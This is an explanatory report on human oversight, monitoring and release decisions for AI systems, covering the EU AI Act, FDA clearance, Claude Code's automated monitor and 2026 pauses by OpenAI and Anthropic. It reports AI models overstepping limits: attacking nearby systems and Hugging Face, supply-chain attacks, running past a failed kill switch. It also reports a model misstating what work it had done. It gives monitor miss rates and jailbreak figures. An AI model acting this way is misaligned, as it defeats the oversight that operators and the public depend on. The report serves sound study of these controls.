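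g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People working with an AI system did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations, which show how widely individual scores vary.

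The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, adding AI produced a gain (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss (−0.54). Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design for both, illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

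On the hotel reviews, a person who accepted every AI answer would have scored 73 per cent, so the participants' changes introduced more errors than they corrected. On the birds, the AI alone was wrong 27 per cent of the time and people working with it were wrong 10 per cent of the time, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human supervision will add less as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

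The average loss may not hold everywhere. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear gain or loss. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, looked only at generative AI and found a loss again. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

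Pairs of people and AI did better when they divided the work than when both did all of it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the result of an experiment on ordering stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). A language model turned the output of a standard ordering formula into a recommendation, and a person made the final decision. Together they scored about 10 per cent higher than either the model or a person using the formula without the other.

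These averages count every error equally. A clerk who wrongly overrides a few small refunds but stops a mistaken one for a million dollars would lower the agent's accuracy and still be well worth employing.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and medicine as high-risk. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

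For systems that identify people remotely, such as by searching a database of faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border agencies. If each checker independently caught 30 per cent of false matches, the two together would catch 51 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the second checker knew that the first had agreed.

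The main objection to Article 14 is that it assumes an attentive human. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument about oversight rules in general in 2022. He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the rules require, and that the rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. Anthropic's testers could have stopped the dangerous command with one click, but 86 per cent did not.

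Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that human oversight is effective. A regulator could argue that a system fails this requirement if it asks a clerk to approve 200 actions a day. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch and does not explicitly require anyone to measure that share, so a company could meet its wording with a supervisor who catches very few errors.

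### Alternatives to checking everything

The clerk could pick 20 of the 200 actions at random and check them thoroughly, instead of glancing at all of them. This *sampling* would prevent few errors, since the clerk would find only about one a day. But after 20 working days the clerk would have checked 400 actions and found about 20 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at 5 per cent, give or take 2 points. The clinic could also add a few fake errors to the clerk's queue to measure the catch rate, as Anthropic did with its testers. The main reason to sample is statistical, but the testers also did worse over long sessions, which suggests that people check a few items better than many.

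Another option is to ask for approval only when an action cannot be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million agent actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the clerk would have one or two decisions a day, although an agent that handles payments would produce more. People may take requests more seriously when they are rarer and more important. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety. The method also fails if the software wrongly treats an irreversible action as harmless.

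An *automated monitor* is a second program that checks each action and can block it. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. Adding human approval of every action would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The monitor caught real errors less reliably than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the monitor on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The monitor missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, which may be few enough false alarms for people to keep taking them seriously. Because the monitor is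 a Claude model, it may miss some of the same problems as the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

There is little independent evidence on these monitors. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's monitor with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the monitor. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the monitor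 protects against prompt injection.

*Fail-safe stops* need no human attention until they take effect. Claude Code stops and hands control back to the user after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A cap on refunds is similar, because the agent cannot exceed it even when no clerk is watching. How well a stop works depends on what happens next. Waymo's cars stopped during the power cut and blocked the street, and a two-legged robot may fall over when it stops. Stopping the billing agent is easier, because a large refund can usually wait until a clerk can review it.

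## Who decides that a system may be released, and what is checked afterwards?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize software that looks for cancer on scans before anyone can sell it to the clinic. The billing agent needs no such permission, so its supplier decides when to sell it and the clinic decides when to let it handle real money.

This table describes American rules, except where it mentions the European Union:

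| System | Who decides | Evidence required first | What must be reported later | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI | The FDA | Usually, that it is as safe and effective as an earlier device | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The maker; the FDA can order a recall |
| General-purpose models | The developer | The developer's own tests and risk assessment | Serious incidents, under EU and Californian law | The developer; the European Commission can restrict it in the EU |
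| Agents | The developer, then the business that gives it access | Nothing specific to agents | As for the model inside | Either of them |
| Driverless cars | The company, with permits in some states | The maker's own certificate that the car meets federal standards; some states want more | Crashes | The company; the federal regulator can order a recall and a state can suspend a permit |
| General-purpose robots | The maker, then the employer | Usually a risk assessment, often to a voluntary standard | Severe injuries at work | The maker or employer; regulators can act against a dangerous product |

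Only medical AI routinely faces a regulator who judges the evidence before release. Driverless cars come closest to this in California, which issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. Many states require much less, and the federal standards mostly cover the vehicle's brakes, lights and crash protection, not how well its software drives.

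### Clearance by resemblance

Most medical AI devices reach American clinics by a route called 510(k). The company must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. For AI that reads medical scans, this evidence is often a test on stored images rather than a trial with patients.

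A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take another route, called De Novo, as the eye-screening system IDx-DR did in 2018. A device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later devices. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires stronger evidence.

A company that shows its device resembles an earlier one, called the predicate, doesn't have to prove again that this kind of device works. But small losses can add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the FDA accepted any scan reader whose sensitivity was within 2 percentage points of its predicate's (an invented margin). After five such steps, a reader could be 10 points less sensitive than the first one, although every comparison was acceptable.

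A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, American law has let companies agree some changes with the FDA in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of the clinic's scan reader might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, test it on 2,000 images not used in training, and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. If the update passes, the company can release it without a new submission.

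Such a plan works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. It is better suited to a company that trains its own model than to one that rents a language model, because the supplier may change the rented model without warning.

Recalls show some of what goes wrong after authorisation. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3 per cent) had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

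A recall may involve only a software correction, so the 182 recalls did not necessarily all involve dangerous products. The count also misses faults that nobody noticed, and there had been little time for faults to appear in the newest devices. If the clinic's software began to miss more tumours on a new scanner, someone would have to link cancers diagnosed a year or two later to scans the software had cleared.

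### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers of general-purpose models mostly judge their own products. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, which set capability thresholds such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for biological and chemical weapons, for hacking and for AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

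The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that invents a sentence in one in 20 patient letters could still pass. The clinic therefore can't treat a release under this framework as evidence that the model is reliable enough for its letters or refunds.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began the release two days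 later, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because some answers might have leaked into its training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Outsiders have more reason to question the evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. In one test set, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 attempts got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on filters and on monitoring accounts.

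OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A decision to release a system should therefore not rest on tests chosen by one company.

Thresholds also miss behavioural problems. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that its problems included difficulty staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what kind of work it had done. OpenAI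 released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety reasons, but OpenAI sets its own safety standard and could lower it.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI also paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed one large run until 28 August. It paused again in September after a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

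The same report describes a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models. OpenAI had reason to build it because, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automatic kill switch failed on 20 September and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

Each agent task now also needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI wants these documents to develop into full safety cases, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because new and unexpected abilities make the safety of AI harder to argue for than that of an aircraft or a reactor. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

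A company can easily rewrite a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did. It had pledged in an earlier policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one built around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change weakened the promise just as models were becoming more capable. The company's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead.

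Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless stopped general releases of new advanced models and delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research runs continued, and he argued that only a law could make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

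A company that withholds a model from the public still has to decide whether to use it internally. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models might never reach the public because they were harder to control. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

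### Outside checks in December 2026

Few of the outside checks on advanced models are both binding and in force:

| Check | Position in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, once they start |
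| California's law on frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| US government testing before release | Set up under a June 2026 presidential order | No |
| White House accord | Six companies; first deadline is 31 December 2026 | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| UK testing and best practice | Agreements with developers | No |
| Australian safety duties | Announced on 10 November 2026 | Not yet law |

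The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

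The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Act's rules for high-risk uses would affect the clinic more directly, but they take effect later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in July moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A European clinic's scan reader would fall in the second group, while a billing agent that only handles refunds probably falls in neither.

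A recent EU ban makes safeguards a legal condition of release. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems intended to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image generator also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The ability to produce such images doesn't break the ban by itself, so a developer may need evidence that its safeguards work.

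California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies still choose most of what they promise in the framework, and can change it if they publish the new version with a justification. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that laws increasingly use these documents to hold developers to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company's practices meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Illinois also has an audit law, and an audit can check whether a company actually does what its published framework says.

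The US federal government relies on AI companies to cooperate. A June order set up voluntary government scrutiny of advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

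The companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. However, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law and can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety.

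*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a company with lasting access to its systems and staff. They could see failed tests and internal arguments that a visitor with a few days' access would miss. Amodei proposed them in September and committed Anthropic to using them, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Either company can still withdraw its commitment. Much of the testing is still done inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

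AISI depends on the same goodwill because it has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) also cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

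In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the AI Security Institute offered to help developers agree on technical practices that could later become formal standards. It argued that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development, but it expressly did not seek to make any requirement mandatory.

Even a duty to report incidents depends on what counts as one. In October, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a *control incident* as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an attacker's instructions count as instructions. If the billing agent sent large unauthorised refunds without being instructed to, that could be a control incident. The clinic would lose the same money if the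 agent was following an attacker's instruction in tiny print on a patient's receipt, but that would be an ordinary security incident.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main results in January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. At that pace, a developer would release about 23 versions of a model between the trial's first enrolment and the publication of its main results.

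The trial's researchers had to wait up to two years after each screening to see which women developed cancer, so more money would not have shortened the trial by much. Screening software changes less often than a chatbot, but a trial that measured patients' health a year after they used a chatbot would involve a similar wait.

The billing agent is easier to retest, because the clinic usually knows within days whether a refund was right. At 200 refunds a day, it takes 15 working days to complete the 3,000 error-free tests needed to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. That leaves nearly two months before a supplier on OpenAI's schedule replaces the model.

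An update does not make the old evidence worthless. Run both versions on the same cases, and let e be the old version's error rate and d the share of cases on which the two give different answers. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagreed. Therefore

new error rate ≤ e + d

If the old agent got 0.1 per cent of refunds wrong and the new one disagrees with it on 1 per cent, the new error rate is at most 1.1 per cent. A clerk can lower that limit by checking only the disagreements, which would be about 30 in a set of 3,000. The 0.1 and 1 per cent figures are both estimates, and the limit applies only to the software's errors on cases like those in the test. If an update makes radiologists trust a scan reader more, their error rate may change even on scans where the software's answers stayed the same.

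Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the Act's rules for such systems start to apply will generally come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500. This spares companies from redoing the paperwork for every old product, but it also gives them a reason to sell a system just before the deadline and then avoid improving it much.

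### Approval first, or release and watch?

The case for approval before release is strongest when a mistake would hurt people who never chose to use the product, or when nobody could undo it. For example, Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and a developer that publishes an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A company racing its competitors also has a financial reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favor of release.

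The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a version of this case on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any duty to produce safety evidence before release and of any power to halt deployment. The committee argues that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. Australia plans binding duties, independent evaluation and a new regulator, but its announcement left the start date and the companies covered undecided, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wants American law to go further by requiring tests and letting a regulator ban a release.

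Requiring approval also has drawbacks. A regulator can test a scan reader for one stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and approval for all of them would either take years or mean very little. Delay also keeps useful systems from people. If driverless taxis do crash less than human drivers, the longer a city keeps them out, the more avoidable injuries there will be. Strict rules may also protect large companies, because they can afford the paperwork. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned of such "moat digging" when AI companies sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

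Those who favour fast release can also point out that some evidence, such as the record of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, comes only from use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. OpenAI and Anthropic gave his argument some support in 2026, when both accepted expensive delays that no law required. However, they did so after serious incidents, and they chose when the delays would end.

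Monitoring limits harm only if somebody notices a fault quickly and can still repair the damage. Suppose an update makes the billing agent get one refund in 1,000 wrong, and 5,000 clinics each make 200 refunds a day. That is 1,000 wrong refunds a day, or 5,000 if nobody notices for a working week. If the supplier had first sent the update to only 50 clinics, there would have been about 50 wrong refunds in that week. The clinics could correct most of those, so a regulator would have prevented little harm by inspecting the agent first.

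If a scan reader missed tumours, the same staged release would still limit how many women were affected. But a week of monitoring would not reveal the problem, because the missed cancers would take months or years to appear.
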